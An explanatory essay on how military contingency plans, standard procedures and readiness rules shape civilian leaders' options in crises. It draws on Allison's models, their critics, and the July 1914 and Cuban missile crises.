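# How military plans and standard procedures constrain civilian leaders in crises

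## How war plans are written and how options reach a leader

A war plan, also called a contingency plan, states which forces go where, in what order and for what purpose if a named situation arises. Military staffs write these plans in peacetime, often years before anyone needs them. An option is a course of action that advisers put before a political leader for decision, with its forces, timing and expected results. In a crisis, many of the options are plans or parts of plans, because troops can do at short notice only what they are already equipped and trained to do. Organizational theorists call this set of rehearsed actions a repertoire. Much of it consists of standard operating procedures, the fixed rules that tell members of an organization what to do in a recurring situation.

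Historians and political scientists disagree about how tightly this preparation binds presidents, monarchs and ministers. In an influential account, the political scientist Graham Allison argues that leaders mostly choose from options that organizations have already prepared. Critics answer that a determined leader can get other options. Judging between these views requires knowing who writes a plan, who reads it before the crisis, and what a leader can still change once the crisis has begun.

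### What a plan contains and why armies need one

Planners preparing to defend an ally's port against a neighbouring state, for example, start with assumptions, which they cannot know but have to treat as true, such as that the ally will open its airfields and that there will be ten days' warning. They set an objective, which might be to hold the port or to push the invader back over the border. They list the forces, down to particular divisions and squadrons, and schedule the order in which units board ships, trains or aircraft. They choose targets, such as the bridges the invader needs. They also name the event that triggers the plan, which could be the invasion itself or only the massing of troops near the frontier, and in the second case the political decision comes before anyone has fired.

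For most of history commanders did without war plans. The sociologist Richard Hamilton, in *War Planning*, the opening chapter of a book on 1914 he edited with Holger Herwig, finds no war plan behind Napoleon's march to Austerlitz or George Washington's campaigns. In late 1776 Washington retreated across New Jersey and over the Delaware, saw a chance, and crossed back to win at Trenton. Later in the nineteenth century, armies and the weight of their weapons and supplies grew enormously, and such improvisation stopped working.

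A railway example with invented round numbers shows why. Suppose a division needs 50 trains and the journey takes 20 hours. The line could carry a train every half hour, but the station at the far end has only four platforms that are long enough, and each train takes four hours to unload, so trains can arrive no faster than one an hour. If the first train leaves at hour 0, the fiftieth leaves at hour 49, arrives at hour 69 and is unloaded by hour 73. The division takes three days to move, and a second division bound for the same station has to wait two days to start. Somebody must also decide beforehand whether the guns travel in the fifth train or the forty-fifth, because the later train arrives 40 hours after the earlier one and the infantry may have to fight without guns in the meantime.

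Suppose that at hour 24 the head of government wants the division on a different frontier. Twenty-five trains have left. Five have reached the station, twenty are still on the line, and the other half of the division is in barracks. Turning the trains round means clearing a path for them, finding another station and feeding the troops on the way, and nobody has worked out a timetable for any of it. An airlift is limited by parking space, fuel and rested crews at the receiving airfield instead of by platforms, but the arithmetic is much the same.

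### The American planning cycle

In the United States, civilians open and close the planning cycle. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense*, section 113 of Title 10 as it stood in late 2024, the secretary must issue written Contingency Planning Guidance every two years, or more often if needed. The president approves it, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, advises on it. In this guidance the secretary ranks the plans by priority, projects the forces available for them, sets the objectives that the armed forces should plan to achieve, and lays down the policy assumptions, including the role of foreign partners. (In September 2025 President Trump gave the Department of Defense a second name, the Department of War, by an executive order that left the legal name alone.)

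The rest of the cycle follows a Department of Defense instruction, *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020). The under secretary of defense for policy, the civilian who runs the Pentagon's policy office, prepares the guidance. A combatant command, a headquarters that plans and runs operations for a region or for a function such as cyber operations, then drafts the plan. Normally, its commander writes plans only for "directed scenarios", meaning situations that someone higher up has named, but commanders may also start planning on their own initiative.

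The draft typically goes through three reviews, each consisting of one or more meetings or exchanges of papers. Officials in the policy office hold their own sessions before the secretary's.

The first review, mission analysis, comes early in the drafting. Civilians and officers settle what the problem is, what the adversary might do and what would count as success. The secretary can also direct the command to develop additional options. This is probably the easiest time to request one, because nobody has yet built a movement schedule around a different option.

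At concept approval, the command presents the courses of action it considered and the one it proposes. The secretary checks whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether a successful operation would solve the strategic problem at an acceptable risk. The participants also review the decision points, the moments during execution when the secretary or the president must give approval again, and make a first estimate of whether there are enough troops, supplies and transport.

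Plan approval, the last of the three, covers how the finished plan would manage escalation, whether the forces are ready, whether ships and aircraft can get through under attack, and whether another plan needs the same units. The under secretary can recommend approving the plan, approving it on condition of specified changes, or returning it to the command with further guidance. The chairman separately gives the secretary an assessment of military risk. The Joint Staff, the chairman's headquarters, does much of the work on that assessment.

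A plan can still change after it is approved. A commander must report in writing when new conditions make a plan much riskier or undermine its feasibility, and may ask for new guidance at any point in the planning. The policy office proposes a twelve-month schedule of reviews, and new guidance is due within two years.

The president has a small part in war planning, approving the guidance while the secretary of defense approves the plans. The Department of Defense confines plans to people with a "mission-critical role" in producing, approving or executing them, and the under secretary oversees what other departments may see. So a president or a secretary of state may well first see a plan in the week when it might be used. Secrecy caused a similar problem in 1914. Hamilton describes how, after a key decision-maker died during the crisis, two groups of Italian leaders were at one point moving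 to carry out different plans. The American rules give civilians many chances to object, but a secretary with dozens of other duties may raise few objections.

### Levels of detail

Few war plans are scheduled in anything like the detail of a train timetable. The December 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the U.S. armed forces' basic text on planning, distinguished four levels of planning detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the publication the "keystone document" for joint planning on their *Joint Publications Planning Series* page. It is doctrine, which the Joint Staff has described since January 2019 as official advice that leaves the commander's judgment paramount.

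| Level | Name | What the planners have written | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | A comparison of possible courses of action, with a recommendation | Nearly everything a unit needs in order to move |
| 2 | Base plan | The concept of the operation, the major forces, a rough timeline | Most annexes and the movement schedule |
| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened operation plan with the main annexes | In most cases, a detailed movement schedule |
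| 4 | Operation plan | The full plan, all annexes, and a schedule for moving each unit | An order to execute, and updating |

The schedule at the fourth level is called time-phased force and deployment data. It is a modern counterpart to the railway example, a database that lists units, cargo, ports, and the required loading and arrival dates. Building one can take a year or more, so staffs do it only for the contingencies ranked highest in the guidance. An adviser who tells a president that "there is a plan for that" may mean a database of this kind or a few pages comparing options.

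### From warning order to execute order

In a crisis the same offices go through similar steps in days, sometimes hours. A commander or an intelligence agency reports an event, and the president's senior advisers meet in the National Security Council or one of its committees. The chairman, acting for the secretary, sends the combatant commander a warning order that describes the situation, states an objective and sets a deadline for proposing courses of action. The commander's staff looks for an existing plan that roughly fits and adapts it, or, if there is none, starts planning with whatever forces are within reach.

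The combatant commander responds with a commander's estimate, which usually lays out several courses of action and recommends one. The Joint Staff and the policy office review it, and the secretary and the chairman brief the president. Forces may already be moving by then, since the secretary can order a deployment before the president has decided whether to fight. Once the president chooses, the chairman transmits an execute order telling the commander to begin at a stated time. The chairman commands no forces, and authority runs from the president to the secretary to the combatant commander.

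Civilians can step in at several points along the way:

- **The warning order.** If the objective reads "punish", the commander will design different options than if it reads "deter". Whoever settles that one word has shaped the briefing before it takes place.
- **The commander's estimate.** The secretary can send it back and ask for a course of action that is missing. The price is time.
- **The briefing.** The president can strike out a target, shrink the force, postpone, refuse everything, or ask what happens on the third day.
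- **The execute order.** It can contain limits, and decision points at which the commander must stop and ask again.
- **Execution.** The president can halt or recall forces, as long as messages get through and the units have not yet done the thing in question.

Each intervention tends to be harder than the one before it, for the same reason that the division was harder to redirect at hour 24 than in barracks.

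### DEFCON and rules of engagement

Standing instructions operate alongside any plan and shape what forces do while leaders are still deliberating. One set is tied to DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, the United States scale of military readiness from 5 (normal) to 1 (maximum). The Joint Chiefs introduced it in 1959. Different commands can be at different levels at the same time. Each level has a checklist that staffs have written beforehand: recall crews from leave, load weapons, disperse aircraft to other airfields, man the emergency command posts. A president who approves a move from 4 to 3 approves every step on the list, even if no one has read the steps aloud.

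Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom the military may use force. The United States keeps a standing set that applies everywhere unless somebody changes it. The core rule is self-defense, which gives a commander the right and the duty to protect the unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. Judging hostile intent may fall to a ship's captain with an unidentified aircraft closing at low altitude. For a particular mission, the secretary of defense or a senior commander can add supplemental measures that loosen or tighten the standing rules, such as forbidding ships to go within 20 miles of a coast or requiring permission from Washington before anyone fires on a radar site. These measures are often the most practical way for a civilian to control an operation without redesigning it, provided that somebody anticipates the situation.

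### "The plan" as a moving target

Because war plans are revised so often, the phrase "the plan" can mislead. Hamilton objects to the word "plan" because it suggests fixity, and prefers "planning", a continuous and often disorderly process. The names of the 1914 documents reflect this repeated revision. France went to war with Plan XVII, and Russia with a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule No. 19A. The chapter describes anxious, poorly informed people making last-minute reversals, and Hamilton writes that the picture of leaders reaching for a finished document and following its prescriptions "could hardly be more mistaken".

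Yet by the same account, five of the six major European powers opened the war along the principal directions of their plans. The exception was Italy, which declared neutrality. The two observations are compatible because staffs revise a plan over months and years, while a crisis lasts days or weeks. A leader therefore gets the current version, plus whatever changes the staff can make in the time left. The evidence on mobilization bears on how large those changes could have been in 1914.

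### July 1914 and October 1962

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary obtained a promise of German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered a partial mobilization (one covering only some forces or districts) on 29 July and a general mobilization on 30 July. Germany mobilized and declared war on Russia on 1 August, declared war on France on 3 August, and invaded Belgium on 4 August. Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

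On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed sites for Soviet medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and gathered a group of advisers that became known as ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of weapons shipments to the island, which he called a "quarantine", and it took effect two days later. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

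## The view that leaders choose from plans already written

Early accounts of the Cuban blockade mostly treated the United States as a single decision-maker that wanted the missiles out, compared the alternatives and chose the best one. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that such explanations leave out most of what happens inside a government. He wrote the paper for a meeting of American political scientists, published a version in their association's journal in 1969, and followed it with the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971.

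Allison explains the 1962 blockade of Cuba with three models. In Model I, the government acts as a single decision-maker. In Model II, the organizational process model, government actions are the output of large organizations following their routines. In Model III, policy results from bargaining among senior officials. Anyone who thinks leaders choose from plans already written is relying on some version of Model II.

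He compares the models to ways of interpreting a chess game. People who can see only the board assume that one player is moving the pieces towards checkmate. But the pieces might belong to several organizations, each moving its own set by a fixed routine, so that the king's rook, bishop and pawns keep repeating the same planned attack. An observer would probably need to watch several games to suspect this.

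### From business firms to armies

Allison took the model largely from scholars of administration and business. Herbert Simon had argued that people in organizations lack the time and attention to compare every alternative, and so tend to accept the first one that is good enough. Richard Cyert and James March developed this into a theory of companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In a department store they studied, buyers set most prices by adding a standard markup to the cost rather than estimating what each item would sell for.

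Several of their ideas reappear in Model II. Organizations deal with conflicting goals one at a time, without settling which matters most. They avoid estimating an uncertain future, look for new solutions only when a problem becomes pressing, and learn slowly. Allison admitted that applying these ideas to government was a stretch, because its work is less routine and harder to quantify than a company's. He also had few studies of how foreign-policy organizations behave, and he called his propositions tendencies that hold "more or less".

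### Procedures, programs and repertoires

Standard operating procedures are usually simple, so that large numbers of ordinary people can learn them and apply them without argument. Allison uses the word "program" for a cluster of rehearsed procedures that produces a particular action, such as engaging an enemy unit or building a base. These programs make up an organization's repertoire, which Allison says is always short.

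He uses American football to show why. Eleven players cannot each do whatever seems necessary at the moment, and the quarterback has no time to instruct each of them. Instead, the quarterback calls a play they have practised. The quarterback can call a different play from the book, but a play nobody has practised is close to useless, however clever it is.

An organization's repertoire depends on what it expects to face. Its members cannot know the future, so they prepare for a few standard scenarios. In the 1960s the U.S. Air Force's Tactical Air Command prepared mainly for combat against enemy aircraft, and it designed planes, trained pilots and scored its own readiness accordingly. Allison reports that this scenario changed little even though the war in Vietnam called much more for supporting troops on the ground. Concerns about budgets and careers also favor the existing scenario. By his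 account, the Air Force tried especially hard to avoid a smaller share of the defense budget and slower growth in the number of its pilots.

### Allison's three claims

Allison's first claim is that government acts are organizational outputs. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 physically consisted of privates obeying lieutenants, who obeyed captains, with all of them advancing and firing according to the Chinese army's routines. Leaders in Beijing could decide whether to send the army and could "trim the edges" of what it did, but years of training had already determined how several hundred thousand men would march and shoot.

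The second claim, the boldest of the three, is that existing routines, together with the people and equipment that carry them out, "exhaust" the choices that can have any effect. China's leaders could consider entering the Korean War only because they had trained soldiers whom they could get to North Korea. Leaders and their advisers may imagine and discuss many other courses of action, but on this view an order that no organization can carry out changes very little. Allison adds that leaders do not always realize how few effective choices they have.

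The third claim is that earlier outputs frame the problem before the leader sees it. Organizations discover the problem, supply the information and often make the first moves. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, rather than two weeks earlier or a week later, because of intelligence agencies' routines for collecting reports and scheduling flights. Allison quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's special counsel, who wrote that presidents rarely if ever make decisions on a "clean slate", because earlier decisions confine them. Allison concludes that the leader's formal choice is almost always an anticlimax by the time it is made.

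The claims are not equally secure. It is hard to deny that soldiers carry out military action by routine, but how much the routine affects the result varies. A president can safely ignore whether a blockading ship signals by flag or by radio, but not whether it fires at a ship that refuses to stop, which could start a war. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which in turn depends on what one counts as an existing routine.

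### Why a program is hard to change once it starts

Allison writes that an organization cannot substantially change a program in a particular situation. He does not explain why, but one reason may be that nobody has worked out the altered version beforehand, as with the division that was so hard to redirect at hour 24. The difficulty increases with the number of people involved, so Allison expects programs to matter most in large and complex actions.

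If so, small units should adapt better than large ones. *The Fog of Organizations* (Munson, 2013), a retired Marine officer's review of the second edition of Allison's book, describes this pattern in Iraq. Individuals and small units adjusted to the insurgency much faster than the American military as an institution, whose senior officials at first resisted even using the word "insurgency". Commanders then issued repeated directives and ordered new courses, but it still took months or years to change the way many units fought. This is one officer's judgment, though an informed one.

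Allison writes that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organizations do. He quotes Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before. Organizations also change on their own, usually slowly but sometimes sharply after an undeniable failure. Change prompted by such a failure tends to come too late to help the leader who is dealing with it.

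Allison concludes that the best forecast of what a government will do tomorrow is what its organizations are doing today, with small differences. His example is Pearl Harbor, for which he relies on the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. By 7 December 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its naval codes, and news that Japanese diplomats were burning papers. Someone reasoning from goals would have expected the fleet to be at sea, patrol planes in the air, and the warning center fully staffed. Instead, the Navy did almost exactly what it had done on 6 December.

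The rule of predicting "the same as yesterday" works well for Pearl Harbor, though partly because of how Allison selected the case. That prediction will be right on most days in any organization. Its value in a crisis depends on how often it is right when leaders are trying to change what the organization does. Pearl Harbor is only weak evidence on that, because nobody in Washington had ordered the fleet to sea.

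### When no program fits

When a situation resembles none of the standard scenarios, members of the organization have to search for a response. Allison, following Cyert and March, describes this search as simple-minded. A specific problem prompts it, and the aim is to remove that problem. People look first near the symptom. If they find nothing there, they consider actions close to what they are already doing. Their training and experience influence what they notice, and they do not survey all possible actions and rank them.

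This went wrong in a small way in 1940, when General George Marshall, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch within military intelligence to evaluate information. The intelligence staff grew as he had requested, but most of the new people went into its existing work against espionage and subversion, which was still practically its only concern at the end of 1941.

Allison applied the same reasoning to surrender, which he argued no organization prepares for. Officers and officials cannot draft options for something their colleagues would call treason. He therefore expected a government's first moves towards surrender to be clumsy, with diplomats making tentative approaches while the army fought on as before, sending the enemy contradictory signals. He made this forecast about North Vietnam in 1968, but it was never tested because North Vietnam won the war.

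If the argument is right, leaders in any crisis without a plan will hear first from the organization whose existing programs are closest to the visible problem, and it will propose variants of what it already does. An option that needs several organizations to work together in an unfamiliar way will arrive later and in less detail, and if leaders choose it, the result will differ considerably from the design. Leaders may also mistake the most prepared option for the best one, because it comes with forces, timings and a confident briefing.

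Munson gives two examples. American planners preparing the 2003 invasion of Iraq worked from an existing, partly finished plan. The military had organizations that excelled at conventional battle, but none responsible for planning what should follow it. Ten years later, when President Obama asked what the United States could do about the war in Syria, the Department of Defense could put together the cleanest options because it could do so alone, and diplomacy looked messy in comparison. Munson is rightly tentative about Syria, since Obama had not used force against the Syrian government when Munson wrote, and a president can recognize the tidiest option and still turn it down.

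Organizations outside government also often consider few options. Munson cites the management scholar Paul Nutt's study of 168 business decisions, in which only 29 percent of the organizations considered more than one alternative. That fits Allison's account, but it does not show that existing routines were the cause. Managers may consider a single alternative because they are in a hurry or because their boss has already decided.

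### Four ways in which preparation can bind a leader

People who say that a plan constrained a leader may mean any of four things, and a leader would need a different remedy for each.

Sometimes the military has no plan for the option a leader wants. Allison says that Tsar Nicholas II could choose only between full mobilization and no mobilization in 1914. Russia did order a partial mobilization on 29 July, so Allison must mean that the army had no workable way to carry one out. A leader cannot create a missing plan just by giving an order, and the only remedies are time or preparation years earlier.

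An option may also exist only as part of a larger plan. In October 1962, ExComm members who wanted to bomb the missile sites alone received an Air Force plan that also included airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. In such cases the forces can do what the leader wants, but the planners have combined it with other actions. A civilian who knows what the plan includes can ask the planners to separate the parts, if they have a few days to do it.

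A military plan's schedule can force leaders to decide early. Germany's plan in 1914 depended on defeating France before Russia was fully mobilized, so every day of Russian preparation left Berlin less time for diplomacy. A leader in this position may lose good options within days. A plan that suffers less from delay would help, but it must be written before the crisis.

Finally, organizations carry out some routine actions that nobody at the top has ordered. According to Munson, Soviet units in Cuba followed standard procedure and built their missile sites without camouflage, although leaders in Moscow believed that the missiles would be better hidden. In such a case, the leader's choice may have been entirely free, but problems arise afterwards when the other side reads routine details as deliberate. Munson also cites a warning from the second edition of Allison's book, written with the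 historian Philip Zelikow, that when several organizations run their programs at the same time, the routines can interact in ways that no one foresaw.

Each mechanism needs separate evidence. Proof that Russian staff officers had no usable plan for partial mobilization does not show that a schedule forced the tsar to act. A navy that follows its manual too closely may embarrass a president even if he had every option he wanted.

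### From narrow menus to war

Leaders who have only two options can still choose the peaceful one, so a lack of options does not by itself cause a war. A rigid plan contributes to a war only if three conditions hold. First, the leaders must have preferred some outcome short of war; otherwise, the plan merely carried out their wishes. Second, they must have been unable to change the plan in the time available, or believed they were. Third, carrying it out must have brought the fighting closer, for example by frightening the opponent into moving first. Levy (1986) devoted an article, *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, to this connection between routines and war.

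It also matters why a plan is not changed. It may be too rigid to change, as a railway schedule is once the trains are running. Or the soldiers may be unwilling to change it, because they believe in its strategy, distrust civilian amendments or do not want to admit that an alternative exists. Allison's model covers both cases, and they look much the same to a head of government, because in both a general says that the plan cannot be changed. But a leader can overrule or replace an unwilling general, which does not help when no alternative timetable exists.

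Levy returned to 1914 in a study published in 1990–91 and concluded that leaders had some room for manoeuvre but not much, and that they had less as the crisis went on. He attributed the high probability of war at the outset to the structure of power and alliances, the leaders' interests, and domestic problems in each state. His finding that leaders had few options does not by itself support Model II, because tight constraints can come mainly from sources other than military plans.

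The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued far more strongly for the power of plans. In *War by Timetable* (1969), he traced the outbreak of the First World War to the great powers' mobilization schedules, all of which depended on railways, and described the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". The argument can be generalized. Each army plans to be ready no later than its rival, so when one country mobilizes, perhaps only as a warning, the others must follow or accept a dangerous disadvantage. If even one plan goes straight from mobilization to attack, with no point at which the army can wait, mobilizing as a warning leads to a war that nobody chose.

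Taylor's argument goes well beyond what Allison's model requires, because it leaves leaders no decision at all, not even a choice between two plans. It is therefore easier to refute, since it fails if leaders in the decisive capital wanted war or could have stopped the sequence. Historians have never settled the matter, and a contributor to the H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) forum on July 1914 still called it "vexed".

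Allison and Taylor both treat the limits on leaders mainly as by-products of size and complexity. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thinks these limits also tend to favor the interests of particular groups within organizations. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, revises a 1994 article. In it he assumes that leaders intend to act rationally, but that organizations influence what leaders believe, which options they have and how their decisions turn out. He combines Simon's point about limited calculation with the idea that large organizations consist of competing groups with their own interests. A routine can survive because it suits a command or a service, even when it is bad for the country.

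Sagan uses this to argue that officers favour preventive attack more than civilians do. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to forestall an attack that is about to come. He offers five reasons. Selection and training incline officers to expect war sooner or later, which makes "better now than later" persuasive. They learn to define victory in military terms and give less weight to diplomatic and moral harm. They prefer offensive and decisive operations, because an attacker can use standard plans under conditions it chooses while the enemy has to react. They plan in small steps, so they focus on the coming war rather than the peace after it. Finally, they regard the postwar world as the politicians' job.

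If Sagan is right, leaders receive few options, and these tend to be large, fast and offensive because such options suit the planners. Waltz objects that military leaders have been no more likely than civilians to recommend force in crises. Sagan replies that this may be true of military interventions in general, but that preventive war is a special case. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows his argument considerably. The narrower argument gives civilian leaders a reason to distrust advice favouring a preventive attack, but much less reason to expect bias in every military option.

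### What would count against the view

Almost every military action uses existing units with existing training, so a determined defender of Model II can describe nearly any action as a small variation on the repertoire. No event could then count against the model. Testing it requires deciding beforehand what the repertoire contains. A fairly strict rule would include only actions that had a written plan and that the forces had rehearsed in, say, the previous two years.

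With such a rule, the strongest evidence against the view would be a leader who asked mid-crisis for something outside the military's existing plans and procedures, got it in time, and saw the forces carry it out roughly as designed. A few dozen commandos improvising a raid would hardly weaken Allison's argument, because he ties the importance of programs to the number of people involved. An army that redirected its deployment within a week, without chaos, would weaken his argument a great deal and nearly refute Taylor's.

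The view would also be weaker if leaders chose the prepared option because they wanted it. Showing that the plans constrained leaders requires a case in which a leader tried to choose something else. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately in 1914. If that is correct, the timetables explain how the war began much better than why. Records showing that civilians had read and approved the plans years earlier would also weaken the view, because those civilians would then be partly responsible for the limited options.

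Allison says that the Air Force was wrong when it told Kennedy in 1962 that it could not be confident of destroying the missiles in a limited strike, and that civilian experts found the strike feasible in the second week of the crisis. This supports his third claim, since what officers told the president framed his choice. But it counts against his second claim, because the aircraft and crews could apparently do something that nobody had offered.

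A last difficulty is that leaders may know the theory. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), which blamed inflexible mobilization timetables for the First World War. The National Interest's review essay *The Great War* calls that interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. A president who expects to lose control of events to routines will ask more questions about them, and may keep control for that reason. A crisis in which procedures did no harm is therefore weaker evidence against Model II if the leader was monitoring them.

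## The view that political leaders stay in control of the plans

A president who dislikes an option can send it back, ask a different office for another, or dismiss the official who brought it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison and other writers on bureaucracy had badly underrated these powers. He held that presidents create much of the organization around them, and that its routines bind them mainly where they have not bothered to intervene. The historians Marc Trachtenberg and Holger Herwig make a similar argument about the emperors and ministers of 1914.

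### How a president controls the officials

Model III, Allison's bargaining model, treats the president as one player among several, though a strong one. Krasner objects that the president picks most of the other players. Department heads are more likely than randomly chosen candidates to share the president's beliefs. They also owe their jobs to the president and lose them if they disagree for too long. The president also decides whom to listen to. In October 1962, Robert Kennedy's position as attorney general did not entitle him to a say about missiles, but he was the president's brother and became one of the most important members of ExComm.

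A president who spends time on an issue can also make the departments produce alternatives, or give several of them the same request. Nixon apparently built a staff under his national security adviser whose only interest was keeping his confidence. Even standard procedures leave the president some room, because he can choose which agency does a job and have staffs break a program into its procedures and recombine them. Krasner admits that this takes time and effort.

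Allison had said that governments will do tomorrow roughly what they are doing today. Krasner counters with two then-recent events, Nixon's visit to China after two decades of hostility and his new economic policy, which included a freeze on wages and prices. Existing routines would not have led to either. But neither required much from the armed forces. A presidential visit takes an aircraft, some diplomats and a host government that agrees to it. The examples therefore show that presidents can reverse a policy, which is much easier than redesigning a military operation in a week.

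Krasner's argument is stronger on the discovery of the missiles in Cuba. Allison had attributed its timing largely to the intelligence agencies, including a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force over who would fly the U-2s. Krasner notes that on 10 September the committee that directed the flights restricted them over western Cuba. New anti-aircraft missiles there had made losing a plane more likely, and a loss would have embarrassed Kennedy, who was publicly urging patience. On 4 October, after consulting him, the committee allowed the flights again. The quarrel took up the next five days. A U-2 flight was attempted on 9 October, but the engine failed. Bad weather caused further delay, and the successful flight took place on 14 October. The agencies' rivalry therefore explains about five of the 34 days between 10 September and 14 October, and caution that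 Kennedy shared explains most of the rest.

All these powers depend on the president's attention. Krasner says that organizations set policy when the president is not paying attention, and that what presidents pay attention to reflects their values. Bendor and Hammond (1992) cite some support for this in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. Kohl (1975) tested several models of how presidents deal with subordinates and found that bureaucratic bargaining flourished largely when the president and top aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

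A defender of Allison can accept that finding and still reply that presidents cannot follow every issue they care about, and that military plans seldom look urgent before a crisis. A president who first sees a plan in the week when it might be used has the same legal power to change it as before, but is much less able to use that power.

Krasner concedes that in a short crisis a president may have to accept options that he could have changed with more time. This is a large concession because the dispute matters most in short crises. Krasner also finds Allison more convincing on how organizations carry out decisions than on how leaders reach them. Kennedy watched the blockade closely but still had great difficulty controlling events at sea.

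### Blaming the machine

Krasner also worried about democracy. Voters punish a government by removing it, which makes sense only if the people they remove were in charge. If the same procedures constrain every president, there is little point in replacing one with another. His example was the Vietnam War. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, called it a war that no president had "desired or intended". But Krasner thought that Kennedy's and Johnson's beliefs and pride had produced it, and that leaders may well prefer to look "ineffectual rather than evil".

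Krasner's point is more useful as a warning about evidence than as an argument that presidents can control the armed forces. Leaders have an interest in saying afterwards that the generals gave them no choice, so historians should look for a record of what those leaders asked for. But a convenient excuse may still be true. It would be bad for democracy if presidents could not control the armed forces, but that is no reason to think they can.

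Leaders' control also depends on when they ask for other options. Suppose a defense secretary skips the early reviews of a plan, and when a crisis breaks out two years later, the only detailed option is a very large attack. Allison is right that the secretary is constrained during the crisis, because there is no time to prepare a smaller attack. But Krasner is right to blame the secretary, who could have asked for one at the first review. Blame is harder to assign if that secretary has left office. A successor appointed a month before the crisis has had almost no chance to read the plan, and it seems unfair to hold the successor responsible for more than the choice among the existing options.

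### Recombining the routines

Bendor and Hammond, also political scientists, attacked the logic of Model II. They read Allison as arguing that organizations behave in simple and predictable ways because the people in them follow simple rules, and they reject that inference. They also find his comparison with chess odd. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet there are more possible games than anyone will ever play. A navy has more kinds of units, each with more procedures, and it operates in more varied conditions.

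Suppose a force has rehearsed five modules: reconnaissance flights, sending warships to a coast, an air strike on one airfield, landing troops at a port, and evacuating civilians. If planners can use or omit each module, they have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, including doing nothing. A sixth module would double the number to 64.

In practice, many of the 32 combinations are impossible. Suppose the air strike needs reconnaissance first, the landing needs warships, and the landing and the evacuation need the same helicopters. Reconnaissance and the strike can then be combined in three ways (neither, reconnaissance alone, or both), and the other three modules in five. That gives 3 × 5 = 15 combinations, or 14 without the one in which nothing happens.

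Even these are not all ready for use. Planners have to settle questions about any two modules that run at the same time, such as who clears the airspace and who waits if the other is late, and five modules make ten pairs. If a staff needs six hours to check one combination, checking all 14 takes three and a half days. Units are also less likely to carry out a combination well if they have never practised it. And a president can ask for part of a plan only after learning that the plan can be divided, which a briefing on the whole plan may never mention. Still, 14 options are far more than one, so a short list of procedures does not mean that the list of possible actions is equally short.

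Bendor and Hammond describe several other ways in which simple rules produce complicated behaviour, and one of them shows the limits of their argument. The rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 3.7, and repeats. Starting from 0.4, the sequence runs 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, and it never settles down, although the rule stays the same. An organization that behaved like this would not be simple, but a president could hardly steer it. Complicated behaviour helps a leader only if the leader can choose which behaviour occurs. Bendor and Hammond say that their point is theoretical and do not claim that any particular agency follows such rules.

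They also argue that an organization can be more reliable than its parts. When the U.S. Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on a key component so that one failure would not stop the project. If *n* independent teams each have a probability *p* of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A president could use the same method to get options. If three staffs each have a 30 percent chance of designing a workable limited strike by Friday, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

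The calculation assumes that the staffs fail for unrelated reasons. Three staffs whose officers went to the same schools and use the same target list will tend to fail together, so the true figure could be much closer to 30 percent. People with different training are more likely to help. Bendor and Hammond mention environmental analysts who joined the Army Corps of Engineers and whose questions about water projects were standard in their own field but seemed alien to the engineers. In a military crisis, however, outsiders may not get the clearance to see the plans or the time to understand them.

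### Do officials advise what their jobs would suggest?

Critics also question Allison's account of the advisers. He had endorsed, with qualifications, the saying that where officials stand on an issue depends on where they sit in government. In October 1962 the generals wanted to use force, as one would expect from the saying, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, at first called for a diplomatic response.

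The political scientist Robert Art, who published a critique of the bureaucratic approach in 1973, thought that senior officials often share an outlook. As Bendor and Hammond report, he pointed out that American leaders were unanimous about intervening in Korea and the Dominican Republic once they had concluded that only force would work. Over Cuba and Vietnam, only one or two principal advisers questioned the need for force. Art asked what bargaining could explain if everyone already agreed. He added that when advisers do split, the president gains freedom because more than one course has support among them.

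If Art is right, being offered mostly military options did not push these presidents into using force, since they and their advisers wanted to use it anyway. Proponents of the organizational explanation can fairly reply that the belief that only force will work is partly a judgment about the alternatives, and a poorly prepared alternative looks worse than a well prepared one. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the advisers thought before anyone briefed them.

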